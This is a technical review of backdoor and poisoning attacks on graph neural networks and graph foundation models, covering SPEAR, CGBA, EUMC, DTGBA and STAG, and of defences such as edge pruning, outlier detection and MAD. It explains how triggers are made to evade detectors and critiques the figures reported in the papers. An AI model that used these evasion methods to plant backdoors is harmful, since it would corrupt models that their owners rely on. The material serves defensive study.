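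A generator computes the changes from the features of the node and its neighbours. Leaving out the neighbours lowered the ASR most on Cora, by 22 points, and by only about one point on OGB-arxiv.

Against an undefended GCN, SPEAR's ASR was 98.9% on Cora, 95.0% on PubMed and 97.0% on OGB-arxiv, within three percentage points of UGBA's on each dataset. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the training nodes, which would be nearly 680 nodes on OGB-arxiv if the percentage is of the whole training graph. With a tenth as many poisoned nodes, the ASR stayed above 89% on PubMed and OGB-arxiv.

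Changing few features does not necessarily mean changing a node only slightly. Ding and colleagues include a term that should keep the altered features $x'_i$ close to the originals $x_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sim} = \sum_{i} -\log\Bigl(1 + \alpha\bigl(1 - \cos(x_i, x'_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The generator's training minimises this term. With $\alpha = 1$, the term equals 0 when the features are unchanged and about −0.41 when the similarity drops to 0.5, so training with the formula as printed favours *larger* changes. The minus sign is probably a typo, but a tester should check the released code before relying on the formula.

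SPEAR's poisoned nodes can be very unlike their neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, Pan and Chen found an average similarity of only 0.09 between poisoned nodes and their neighbours, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes. If they used the same limit of five features, the changes must have been several times as large as the original feature vector to lower the similarity that much. On Flickr, the averages were almost the same, at 0.31 for poisoned nodes and 0.32 for clean nodes.

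SPEAR also requires more access than the attacks that add nodes. *Attack by Yourself* notes that attackers usually cannot alter the links or features of existing nodes. A fraudster can edit their own profile to escape detection but not a rival's to frame them, and may not control the uncertain nodes that the selection rule picks. Ding and colleagues partly address this by letting the attacker exclude protected features, though the attacker must still be able to edit the others. With 95% of the features on OGB-arxiv locked, SPEAR still reached 95.2%, while UGBA fell to 69.6%.

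### Keeping the true labels

Someone who checks the labels of a poisoned training set can find UGBA, DPGBA or SPEAR without looking at the graph. Clean-label attacks poison only members of the target class, so they introduce no wrong labels.

CGBA, by Xia, Zhao and colleagues, in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, resembles SPEAR in that it changes features and adds no edges. The attacker scores each node of the target class and poisons those with the highest scores:

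$$\mathrm{score}(v) = -\bigl(m(v) + 0.01 \cdot \deg(v)\bigr)$$

Here $m(v)$ is a clean surrogate's confidence that node $v$ belongs to the target class, and $\deg(v)$ is the node's number of edges. A node with a confidence of 0.40 and 3 edges scores −0.43, while one with 0.35 and 30 edges scores −0.65, so the attacker prefers the node with fewer edges even though the surrogate's confidence is slightly higher for it. The attacker favors low confidence for the same reason as in Zhang, Ma and Dai's clean-label attack.

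The attacker next uses an explanation method, GraphLIME, to find the 5% of features that matter most to the poisoned nodes, and overwrites them with values trained to raise the surrogate's confidence in the target class. Two cosine penalties are meant to keep the altered node similar to its neighbours and to its original version. Every poisoned node receives the same values in the same positions. On PubMed, well over a hundred nodes therefore share 25 identical values, which a search for duplicates might well reveal.

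Xia and colleagues report an ASR of 96.7% on PubMed against a GCN, with 1% of the training nodes poisoned. Zhang, Ma and Dai later measured a much lower ASR, 71%, for the best of four existing attacks under the clean-label rule, but the set-ups differ, since Xia and colleagues put 70% of the nodes in the training set. The figures from Xia and colleagues may also come from a small sample. All twelve ASRs for CGBA in their main comparison are whole multiples of 1/180, which suggests they used 180 triggered nodes or fewer, although their stated test set, a tenth of PubMed, has nearly 2,000 nodes.

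For graph classification, *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) also reports that keeping true labels made earlier attacks harder for an anomaly detector to find but noticeably lowered their ASR. It proposes DPSBA, which combines true labels with triggers designed to preserve the distribution of clean graphs.

### Triggers taken from the graph itself

An attacker needs several kinds of trigger to make a model assign nodes to any chosen class rather than one fixed class. EUMC, the attack in *Attack by Yourself*, builds these triggers from parts of the attacked graph.

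The attacker samples hundreds of small connected subgraphs, attaches each one to the nodes chosen for poisoning, and records the average change in a clean GCN's class probabilities. A subgraph that raises the average probability of a class by more than 0.2, for example from 0.10 to 0.45, becomes a candidate trigger for that class. The attacker keeps the 40 strongest candidates for each class.

To attack a node, the attacker looks through the triggers for the desired class and picks the one whose features are most similar to the node's. The attacker connects the node to the most similar trigger node and to any others above a similarity threshold. The attacker then trains the whole pool of triggers against a surrogate model, with a similarity penalty like UGBA's. This training changes the triggers' features, so they are no longer exact copies of real subgraphs and aren't guaranteed to still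 fit the data distribution.

With all seven Flickr classes as targets and no defence, EUMC's average ASR was 90.4%, compared with 53.5% for DPGBA and again only about 25% for UGBA. On OGB-arxiv, with forty targets, EUMC averaged 83.8% and the best rival 68.8%. *Attack by Yourself* attributes the rivals' failures to trigger generators that are too simple for many targets. But GTA also uses a generator and reached 93.1% on Flickr in the same test, so UGBA's and DPGBA's stealth constraints may be part of the problem.

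EUMC also needs to poison many nodes. It poisoned 100 on Cora, ten times as many as Dai and colleagues allowed, or roughly one false label for every four or five true ones.

A follow-up attack, CP-GBA, targets models trained differently from the attacker's surrogate. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* reports that, on PubMed, UGBA and DPGBA triggers designed on an ordinary GCN succeeded more than 92% of the time against a GAT. Against GraphPrompt, which pre-trains a model and then adapts it with a small learned prompt, they succeeded only 38.2% and 19.6% of the time, respectively.

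CP-GBA clusters subgraphs around genuine members of the target class and keeps a few representative ones as triggers. It then trains these triggers together with prompts while keeping the underlying model fixed, so that the triggers depend less on any one training method.

### Graph foundation models and graphs with text

A graph foundation model is a large model pre-trained on many graphs so that others can reuse it. Several recent ones handle graphs in which every node carries text, and they use a language model to match each node's surroundings to the meaning of its text. An attacker often supplies words that software then turns into features, so stealth depends on whether the text reads naturally as well as on how the feature values look.

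In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes a backdoored prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts a foundation model to a task, and leaves the model itself unchanged. To activate the backdoor, the attacker rewrites the victim node's text with a language model and attaches trigger nodes whose texts come from a pool of existing ones. Xue and colleagues aim for coherent wording, trigger texts that belong to the data, and very small triggers. Their attack, DTGBA, remained highly effective with a single trigger node.

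*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who both contributes to a public graph and supplies the component that turns text into numbers. This attacker has a lot of access but cannot change labels. The attack, STAG, adds a fixed phrase to the victim's text and attaches new nodes with readable descriptions. A language model writes five candidate descriptions in the style of the target class, and the attacker uses the one closest to the features that work best. A penalty also keeps the mean and variance of the number of edges per node close to their original values.

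Lin and colleagues also correct the weakness of cosine similarity in their training objective by subtracting the distance between the two vectors from the similarity. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) would then score about −19 instead of 1.

Without a defence, STAG's ASR was at least 92.4% on every combination of three foundation models and four datasets. But the standard test used eight trigger nodes per attack and a poison rate of 0.4, which appears to mean 40% of the labelled training nodes. The method also assigns the same text to all eight trigger nodes, and eight identical descriptions around a single node would be easy to find, even if each reads well on its own.

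### What each attack hides

In the table, "labels" means that the attack keeps true labels, and "topology" means that it adds no nodes or edges.

| Attack | What it hides | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| SBA | Feature distribution | Very many false labels; neighbours that do not match |
| GTA | None of these by design | Dissimilar trigger edges; outlying features; false labels |
| UGBA | Budget; edge similarity | Outlying feature values; false labels; new nodes with almost no other contacts |
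| DPGBA | Feature distribution | Dissimilar trigger edges, unless the attacker adds UGBA's penalty; false labels; new nodes |
| SPEAR | Topology; number of changed features | False labels; sometimes a large mismatch between a node and its neighbours |
| CGBA | Labels; topology; edge similarity | The same values in the same positions on every poisoned node |
| EUMC | Edge similarity; feature distribution in part | A large number of false labels; new nodes and edges |
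| CP-GBA | Feature distribution in part | False labels; new nodes and edges |
| DTGBA | Wording; trigger size | A prompt from an untrusted source; rewritten text; at least one new node |
| STAG | Labels; wording; edge counts | A repeated phrase; identical texts on new nodes; a very large budget |

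## Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes

Dai and colleagues proposed a simple defence against earlier attacks in the paper that introduced UGBA. The trigger edges in those earlier attacks often join very different nodes, so edge pruning (Prune) deletes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity. A second version, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of those nodes. Both versions take one pass over the edges, and neither requires the defender to know the target class or train a detector. Most later papers use Prune as a baseline.

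### The procedure

1. For every edge in the training graph, compute the cosine similarity of the two end nodes' features.
2. Choose a cut-off. Dai and colleagues aimed to remove about 10% of edges, which gave cut-offs of roughly 0.1 for Cora, 0.2 for PubMed, 0.4 for Flickr and 0.8 for OGB-arxiv.
3. Delete every edge below the cut-off.
4. For Prune+LD, discard the label of any labelled node at either end of a deleted edge. The node itself stays in the graph.
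5. Train the model on the remaining graph and labels.

The defender can also prune the graph on which the model later makes predictions. A later section covers this choice and the cut-off. Step 4 is needed because a poisoned node keeps its false label after it loses its trigger. Without this step, the model would learn to associate the node's ordinary features with the target class.

In a small example, six papers, A to F, have seven citations among them. An attacker poisons A by giving it a false label and attaching a chain of three trigger nodes, which adds three edges. The table lists the similarity between the two nodes on each edge, both for a trigger built without regard to similarity, as in GTA, and for one built to resemble the nodes around it, as in UGBA.

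| Edge | Dissimilar trigger | Matched trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A–C | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B–C | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B–D | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C–E | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| D–E | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| E–F | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A–T1 (trigger) | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| T1–T2 (trigger) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| T2–T3 (trigger) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Pruning 10% removes one of the ten edges. With the dissimilar trigger, that edge is A–T1. The other two trigger edges remain, but they no longer connect the trigger to any paper, so it cannot influence A. Prune+LD also discards A's false label.

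With the matched trigger, the least similar edge is the genuine citation C–E. Pruning deletes it but leaves A with both its trigger and its false label. Prune+LD also discards the true labels of C and E. If all six papers had labels, this raises the share of false labels from one in six to one in four. To delete A–T1, the defender would have to raise the cut-off above 0.52, which would delete six of the seven citations.

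### The first tests

Dai and colleagues first tried the defence on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, removing the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity. Pruning cut GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%, or to 0.04% when they also discarded labels. SBA-Samp's ASR fell from 61.0% to 8.9% with pruning alone and 3.2% with both. Pruning worked less well against SBA-Gen, whose ASR fell from 70.8% to 31.2% with pruning alone and 15.3% with both. SBA-Gen's trigger features centre on the average of real nodes, so where most papers have similar features, a trigger node probably resembles many of them.

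They then tested all four attacks at the smaller budgets of 10 to 160 poisoned nodes. The figures are ASRs (%), averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

| Dataset | Defence | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Prune | 16.7 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 98.9 |
| Cora | Prune+LD | 15.9 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 95.3 |
| PubMed | Prune | 22.1 | 22.1 | 28.1 | 92.9 |
| PubMed | Prune+LD | 21.6 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 93.1 |
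| Flickr | Prune | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| Flickr | Prune+LD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | Prune | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 93.1 |
| OGB-arxiv | Prune+LD | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 91.0 |

The older attacks' remaining success on Cora and PubMed probably comes mostly from nodes that the model would have assigned to the target class anyway. In 2023, pruning therefore looked like a good defense against the attacks that preceded UGBA.

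UGBA's average ASR stayed above 90% on every dataset, though its ASR against some individual architectures was below that. With Prune on Flickr, the ASR against GAT was 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.5 between runs. With Prune+LD on OGB-arxiv, the ASR against GraphSAGE was 84.6%. Pruning also weakened smaller triggers more. On OGB-arxiv, Prune+LD reduced the ASR of a one-node trigger from 83.0% to 65.2%, but that of a two-node trigger only from 98.9% to 94.0%.

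UGBA also survived pruning in later papers. Pan and Chen measured ASRs between 92.7% and 100% across the four datasets after Prune. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, pruned only the training graph and found ASRs between 91.8% and 99.9%, nearly identical to those without a defence. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* probably copies its Prune results for GTA and UGBA on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv from Dai and colleagues, so these results add little independent support. They match Dai and colleagues' averages to two decimal places, in both clean accuracy and ASR, even though its experiments used larger budgets and a single architecture. Results under Prune conflict for some other attacks, which the section on comparing defences discusses.

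### Why the ranking fails

Pruning relies on trigger edges being at the bottom of the similarity ranking. UGBA's similarity penalty pushes them out of the lowest tenth, because its thresholds were well above the pruning cut-offs for Cora and PubMed, somewhat above for Flickr, and about equal for OGB-arxiv.

Dai and colleagues varied the attacker's threshold and measured the ASR under Prune+LD. To remain effective, UGBA needed a threshold above 0.2 on PubMed and around 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. These are roughly the pruning cut-offs for the two graphs, as expected if similarity determines which triggers survive.

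The ablation mentioned earlier supports this more directly, since UGBA without its similarity penalty did much worse under Prune+LD, even after Dai and colleagues retuned the attack.

An attacker who can see the training graph doesn't need to know the exact cut-off, because they can compute the similarities of its edges and give the trigger edges a similarity near the middle of the range. A defender who raises the cut-off enough to remove the trigger edges also deletes every genuine edge with a lower similarity.

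SPEAR avoids this problem because it adds no edges. Pan and Chen found that its ASR after Prune was between 95.4% and 99.6%, and higher than without a defence on three of the four datasets. This may be because SPEAR can make a node very unlike its genuine neighbours, so pruning may cut the node off from them and leave the model relying mostly on the altered features.

### What pruning costs

A random 80% of OGB-arxiv's nodes form the training graph. An edge stays in that graph only if both of its end nodes do, which happens with a probability of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$:

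$$1{,}166{,}243 \times 0.64 \approx 746{,}000 \text{ edges}, \qquad 746{,}000 \times 0.10 \approx 75{,}000 \text{ deletions}$$

Each three-node trigger has up to three internal edges and one edge to the poisoned node, so 160 poisoned nodes add at most 640 trigger edges. Even if pruning removes all of them, more than 99% of the edges it deletes are genuine. By the same calculation, pruning on Cora deletes about 350 edges, of which at most 40 are trigger edges.

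Dai and colleagues also pruned graphs that nobody had attacked, which shows how pruning affects clean accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. The table gives clean accuracy (%).

| Dataset | No pruning | Prune | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.09 | 79.68 | −3.41 |
| PubMed | 84.86 | 85.09 | +0.23 |
| Flickr | 46.40 | 43.02 | −3.38 |
| OGB-arxiv | 65.50 | 62.16 | −3.34 |

The paper calls the impact on accuracy "negligible", which is fair for PubMed but hard to defend for the other three datasets. The remark concerns the first test on OGB-arxiv, in which pruning lowered accuracy by only 1.1 or 1.2 points on the attacked graphs but by 3.3 points on an unattacked graph. A loss of about that size means roughly a tenth more errors on OGB-arxiv, and a loss of 3.4 points on Cora means about a fifth more.

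It is uncertain exactly how much pruning reduces accuracy, because attacked graphs often lost less than clean ones. On OGB-arxiv, attacked graphs with 160 poisoned nodes lost between 1.3 and 1.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the clean graph. A few hundred trigger edges among 746,000 can hardly explain that difference, so the clean and attacked results may come from slightly different settings. On Flickr, the loss was about 3 points with or without an attack.

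It is even less clear how much discarding labels lowers accuracy. For Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the main results list identical accuracy on clean graphs for Prune and Prune+LD, which would be a strange coincidence if Dai and colleagues had discarded labels and retrained. On Cora's attacked graphs, discarding labels lowered accuracy by a further 2.6 to 3.4 points. Prune+LD can remove many labels because a node loses its label if even one of its edges is deleted. The average node in the OGB-arxiv training graph has about eleven edges, so if the deletions were spread evenly, it would lose its label with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{11}$, or about 69%. The real share is probably lower because edges between dissimilar nodes tend to cluster around unusual nodes.

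The lack of accuracy loss on PubMed seems to come from the dataset. In *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor*, Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues (2024) deleted edges at random from unattacked graphs. A model trained on PubMed with 30% of its edges was as accurate as one trained on all of them. On Cora and OGB-arxiv, deleting a random 10% of edges changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, whereas accuracy fell by 3.3 or 3.4 points when Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% that joined the least similar nodes. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that edges between dissimilar nodes affect accuracy more than random edges do. A dissimilar neighbour may provide information that the node's own features do not, or pruning may leave some unusual nodes with hardly any neighbours.

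Pruning reduced accuracy much more in some later tests. When Zhu and colleagues pruned a Cora graph under a GTA attack that poisoned 5% of all nodes, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 72.5%. When Yang, Tang and colleagues pruned OGB-arxiv under GTA, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. Outlier detection caused almost the same drop on the same graph, so something particular to that poisoned graph may be the cause.

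Pruning also works badly on condensed graphs, which are small synthetic graphs that replace large ones. When *Backdoor Graph Condensation* tested pruning the 20% of edges that link the least similar nodes in such graphs, clean accuracy often fell more than the ASR did.

### Graphs with low homophily

Pruning relies on genuine neighbours having similar features. In a graph where they often don't, a dissimilar trigger edge no longer stands out. Suppose the similarities of genuine edges are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. A GTA-like trigger edge at −0.1 is then more similar than 40% of the genuine edges, so pruning the least similar 10% of edges deletes only genuine ones. If the defender instead deletes every edge below a fixed cut-off of 0.2, this removes the trigger edge but also 70% of the genuine ones.

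*HeteroHBA (2025)* makes a similar argument about heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of node, such as papers and their authors. Genuine neighbours of different types may have very different features, so pruning can delete valid edges and miss poisoned ones.

There is little direct evidence. The closest available test of Prune is on Flickr, which *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* counts among the graphs with low homophily. In tests by Dai and colleagues, pruning stopped GTA completely on Flickr and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. This result is compatible with the argument because Flickr's low homophily concerns classes. Two linked images can belong to different classes and still have fairly similar features, and pruning compares only features.

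Other studies show that backdoors can work on such graphs but do not test pruning there. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* ran DPGBA on Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas, three small graphs of university web pages, with 20 poisoned nodes each. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 92.9% on all three. *FedLSG (2026)*, a defence for models that several parties train together without pooling their data, tested attacks on Chameleon, a graph with 2,277 nodes. The attacks had a considerable ASR but lowered clean accuracy, which would make them easier to notice. Results from citation networks may not carry over to low-homophily graphs, so the owner of such a graph should plot its edge similarities before relying on Prune.

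### Graph reduction as an accidental defence

Owners of large graphs often shrink them to save memory, and this can also disrupt triggers. Zhu and colleagues tested twelve such methods. Six were coarsening methods, which merge each group of nodes into a "super-node" with the group's combined features and most common label. The other six were sparsification methods, which delete edges but leave the remaining nodes' features and labels unchanged. They ran the SBA, GTA and UGBA attacks with three-node triggers on 5% of all nodes, a far larger budget than in the original UGBA tests.

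Coarsening weakened UGBA more than Prune did. For each defense, the table gives the ASR (%) before the slash and the clean accuracy (%) after it.

| Dataset | No defence | Prune | Coarsened to 50% of nodes | Coarsened to 30% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 93.4 / 85.3 | 91.4 / 78.7 | 49.8 / 81.0 | 35.8 / 75.3 |
| PubMed | 83.1 / 85.7 | 81.8 / 84.9 | 57.3 / 85.2 | 56.8 / 84.5 |
| OGB-arxiv | 73.4 / 63.8 | 72.1 / 61.6 | 45.8 / 61.3 | 28.4 / 60.5 |

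Coarsening easily merges the nodes of a small trigger that has only one outside connection. Even when Zhu and colleagues coarsened PubMed only to 90% of its nodes, at least some nodes merged in 71% of the triggers. But merging did not always disable a trigger, and a backdoor that still works on more than a quarter of nodes is a serious problem. The effect also varied widely between architectures, which the averages don't show. With PubMed coarsened to 70%, the ASR fell from 81% to 49% against GraphSAGE but only from 86% to 81% against GCN. Coarsening was generally less effective than Prune against SBA, whose triggers rarely merged.

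Sparsification sometimes made attacks stronger. On PubMed, GTA's ASR rose from 86.0% on the full graph to 90.1% with 90% of the edges kept and 97.7% with 30% kept. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's ASR rose from 73.4% to 90.1% with 70% kept, then fell to 48.4% with 30% kept. GTA's rise from 84.6% to 99.9% on Cora, the largest reported effect on GTA at a mild setting, is less certain. The paper gives GTA's undefended ASR on Cora as 67.3% in one table and 84.6% in another, for what should be the same experiment, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

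Losing genuine neighbours gives a surviving trigger more weight. In the earlier example of a node with four ordinary neighbours and a trigger of 3.0, the average was 0.67. If sparsification deletes two of the ordinary neighbours, the average becomes $(0.6 + 3.0)/4 = 0.9$. Zhu and colleagues also report that the share of nodes with a working trigger stayed near 5% after sparsification, but their figures are hard to reconcile. On OGB-arxiv with 70% of the edges kept, they report that 83% of UGBA's triggers had lost their connection and that 5.8% of nodes still had one. For both to be true, the graph would have to lose about 85% of its nodes while keeping 70% of its edges.

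Prune carries the same risk because it is a form of sparsification. In these tests, Prune raised GTA's ASR on PubMed from 86.0% to 92.2%, whereas Dai and colleagues had seen the ASR fall to 28.1%.

### How to notice that pruning has failed

The defender cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the attacker's trigger, and cannot tell from clean accuracy or the number of deleted edges whether pruning worked. Pruning set to delete 10% of the edges will delete that many even if none of them belongs to a trigger.

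Plotting the edge similarities before choosing a cut-off is a useful check. A separate group at the low end, like the one GTA's trigger edges formed on OGB-arxiv, is a warning sign, and a cut-off just above the group would remove those edges. If the similarities tail off smoothly, the graph may be clean or its triggers may match their surroundings, and the defender cannot tell which by pruning.

With Prune+LD, the defender can also check how common each class is among the discarded labels. Poisoned nodes all carry the label of the target class, so if pruning catches many of them, that class should be unusually common. If the classes appear in their usual proportions, pruning has probably caught few poisoned nodes. This check seems to be untested, and it would work poorly when the budget is small.

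After training, the defender can delete edges at random and see which predictions change sharply. A poisoned node that still has its trigger depends heavily on one or two edges. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, the change averaged 10.7 for nodes poisoned by UGBA on OGB-arxiv, compared with less than 0.8 for clean nodes with one to three edges. The gap was narrower on the low-homophily graph Texas, at 4.1 compared with 1.5 or less. Large changes concentrated in nodes with the same label suggest that some triggers remain. The check does not work for SPEAR. Pan and Chen found that its poisoned nodes reacted to lost edges much as clean nodes did.

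A defender can also look for nodes that are similar to an unusually large part of the graph. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* that UGBA's trigger nodes on Cora were similar to distant nodes as well as the nodes they were attached to, and unusually similar to one another. GTA's and DPGBA's trigger nodes had almost identical features. Clean nodes in OGB-arxiv are also very similar, so a check based on feature similarity can flag them by mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore also check whether the nodes in a suspicious group have nearly the same number of edges.

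Deleting a few surviving triggers does not stop the attack. When *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* removed 17.4% of DPGBA's triggers from OGB-arxiv and trained an ordinary model on the remaining graph, the ASR was still about 80%.

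## Removing anomalous nodes and pruning neurons

Edge pruning compares a node only with its neighbours. It therefore misses the earlier trigger node (10, 20), which points in the same direction as its neighbour (1, 2) but has far larger values than any real node. Outlier detection (OD) compares each node with the whole graph and deletes the nodes that fit worst. Zhang and Dai introduced OD as a backdoor defence in the same paper as DPGBA, the attack they designed to evade it.

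### How outlier detection works

OD ranks nodes by how badly an autoencoder rebuilds them. Zhang and Dai used DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder from 2019 that rebuilds both a node's features and its edges. Its score for a node $v$ is a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$s(v) = (1-\lambda)\,\lVert a_v - \hat{a}_v \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert x_v - \hat{x}_v \rVert_2$$

Here $a_v$ lists which nodes $v$ is connected to, $x_v$ holds its features, and the hats mark the rebuilt versions. The autoencoder's compressed version of a node can capture only common patterns, so the autoencoder rebuilds unusual nodes poorly. Suppose it rebuilds a normal node's features (1, 2) as (1.2, 1.9) and a trigger node's features (10, 20) as (3, 5). The feature errors are about 0.2 and 16.6, so the trigger node ranks first.

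The defender then takes these steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the poisoned graph, triggers included. This needs no labels.
2. Score every node and set the cut-off so that 3% of nodes score above it.
3. Delete those nodes and their edges, and train the classifier on the rest.
4. Keep the autoencoder and the cut-off fixed. When new nodes arrive, score them and everything attached to them, and delete whatever exceeds the cut-off before the classifier makes a prediction.

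Step 4 is easy to leave out. Liu and colleagues, for example, applied OD only during training. A classifier trained on an imperfectly cleaned graph may still respond to triggers, and without step 4, the triggers an attacker adds later reach it without being removed.

In the first test, on PubMed with 40 poisoned nodes, OD cut GTA's ASR from 86.6% to 0% and UGBA's from 92.3% to 0%. It barely affected the two SBA variants, whose ASR fell from 30.4% to 29.6% and from 32.0% to 31.7%, because their trigger features imitate those of real nodes. The results on the other three datasets were similar. On unattacked graphs, OD lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas edge pruning lowered it by more than three points on three of the four datasets in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

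Zhang and Dai list an ASR of 0%, with no variation between runs, for GTA and UGBA on every dataset and architecture. These exact zeros call for some caution, because even a model without a backdoor usually assigns some of the attacked nodes to the target class. When Liu and colleagues found nearly every UGBA trigger on PubMed with their own defence, 3.8% of the attacked nodes still ended up in the target class. Zhang and Dai may have counted an attack as failed whenever OD deleted its trigger, without checking the prediction. OD evidently caught the triggers, but an owner who repeats the test should expect an ASR slightly above zero.

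### Choosing the share of nodes to delete

Deleting a fixed 3% of nodes removes many genuine nodes when the attack is small and misses trigger nodes when it is large. Cora's training graph has about 2,166 nodes, and ten three-node triggers add 30 more. OD deletes 3% of the total, or about 66 nodes, so at least 36 of them are genuine. At most ten of the 66 can be trigger nodes that touch a poisoned node, which agrees with the 15% precision that Liu and colleagues measured for OD against UGBA.

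Pan and Chen allowed 40 poisoned nodes on Cora. If each had a three-node trigger, the attack would add 120 nodes. A 3% cut would delete only about 69 nodes, so at least 51 trigger nodes would remain even if the ranking were perfect. An owner should first estimate how many nodes an attacker could have added, then use that estimate to choose what share to delete.

A large number of triggers can also distort the ranking. The autoencoder trains on the poisoned graph, so if many trigger nodes share almost the same features, it may learn to reconstruct them well. Liu and colleagues warn of this and exclude such groups before training their own autoencoder.

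As with edge pruning, the owner cannot tell from the number of deletions whether the defence worked. A histogram of the errors is a better check. If some errors form a separate group at the high end, the owner can move the cut-off to just below that group.

### Why DPGBA passes

OD barely reduced the ASR of DPGBA, which fell by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points and stayed above 91% on all four datasets. Zhang and Dai plotted the errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv and found that those of trigger nodes were close to the average for clean nodes. To delete the trigger nodes, the owner would have to lower the cut-off so far that a large part of the graph would be deleted too.

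The attack's adversarial training explains this. When Zhang and Dai turned off the part that pushes triggers towards the distribution of real nodes, OD removed almost all of the triggers. The attacker also has an advantage against this detector, DOMINANT, because DPGBA uses it to pick the "typical" nodes that its triggers imitate.

Replacing DOMINANT with DONE, AdONE, AnomalyDAE, GAAN or CONAD did not improve the defence. With these five detectors, the ASR against a GCN was between 90.9% and 98.6%, compared with 92.3% to 98.8% without a defence. All of them look for nodes that deviate from the majority, and DPGBA's triggers avoid such deviation.

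Running edge pruning alongside OD could help against DPGBA, whose triggers do not resemble their neighbours, but it is still unclear how well the two defences work together. Zhang and Dai report that DPGBA still reached an ASR of 88.6% to 94.7% after edge pruning once they had added UGBA's similarity penalty. However, the OD results they list beside these figures are identical to those for the version without the penalty, so they do not establish that the same triggers evade both defences. Liu and colleagues also combined the two attacks and found an ASR above 80% after either defence, but their OD figures for Cora are again identical to those for DPGBA alone.

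### Combining several signals

Later defences look for other traces of DPGBA. MAD, from *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combines three measurements. SimGuard, by Liu and colleagues, looks for nodes that are too similar. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) searches for the small part of a node's surroundings that decides its prediction. The table gives DPGBA's ASR (%) before and after each defence, with the change in clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

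| Dataset | OD | MAD | SimGuard | DMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.7 → 93.9 (−0.1) | 97.7 → 0.5 (+0.5) | 96.3 → 0.9 (+4.4) | 95.6 → 1.4 (−1.6) |
| PubMed | 92.6 → 91.8 (0.0) | 91.9 → 0.7 (−0.2) | 95.0 → 7.8 (+1.4) | 89.9 → 2.1 (−3.4) |
| Flickr | 96.4 → 94.8 (−0.1) | 96.4 → 0.0 (0.0) | 87.1 → 86.1 (+0.3) | 92.2 → 2.5 (−1.8) |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.1 → 92.4 (−0.2) | 93.9 → 0.0 (−0.7) | 92.6 → 0.0 (+1.2) | 94.9 → 1.3 (−2.8) |

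Each column comes from the paper that proposed the defence, with its own budgets and architectures, so small differences between columns mean little.

MAD works as follows:

1. Train two GNNs on the poisoned graph. One supplies an embedding for each node, meaning the list of numbers the network computes for it, and the other supplies class probabilities.
2. Flag the nodes whose feature values have the highest standard deviation.
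3. Flag the edges whose two end nodes have the most distant embeddings.
4. Flag the nodes whose class probabilities have the lowest entropy, which is the measure of uncertainty that SPEAR uses to choose its victims.
5. Delete the flagged edges, and the flagged nodes with all their edges. Then train the final model.

Each test flags the most extreme 3% on Cora and PubMed and 1% on the two larger graphs. Step 4 makes sense because a working trigger causes the model to assign its node to the target class with unusually high confidence. The step also deletes the genuine nodes that the model classifies most confidently, though clean accuracy barely fell.

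The reasoning behind step 2 is that a small neural network cannot imitate real feature values perfectly. On PubMed, Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature over the trigger nodes and found large deviations from real nodes for every attack they tried, including DPGBA. For example, a real node with features (0, 0, 0, 0.4) and a trigger node with (−0.5, 0.6, −0.4, 0.7) both have a mean of 0.1, but their standard deviations are 0.17 and 0.55. However, the standard deviation doesn't depend on which feature has which value. Moving the 0.4 to a different word leaves it at 0.17, so it would not reveal an odd combination of words.

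MAD kept the ASR below 4% against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA on all four datasets. Clean accuracy changed by at most half a point in fourteen of the sixteen combinations of attack and dataset, and the largest loss was 1.5 points, for the clean-label attack on OGB-arxiv. Each of MAD's three tests also greatly lowered the ASR of DPGBA when used alone. Embedding distance on OGB-arxiv was the least effective, leaving an ASR of about 15%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that embeddings are harder to tell apart in a graph with 40 classes.

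Zhao and colleagues report that the ASR drops as MAD's entropy cut-off decreases, although a lower cut-off deletes fewer nodes and should leave more triggers in place. An owner who tunes the cut-off should test whether raising or lowering it reduces the ASR on a graph with a known attack. Zhao and colleagues also describe deleting nodes only as a step before training, so it is unclear what the owner should do with a new node after training. Deleting it because the model is too confident would leave it without a prediction.

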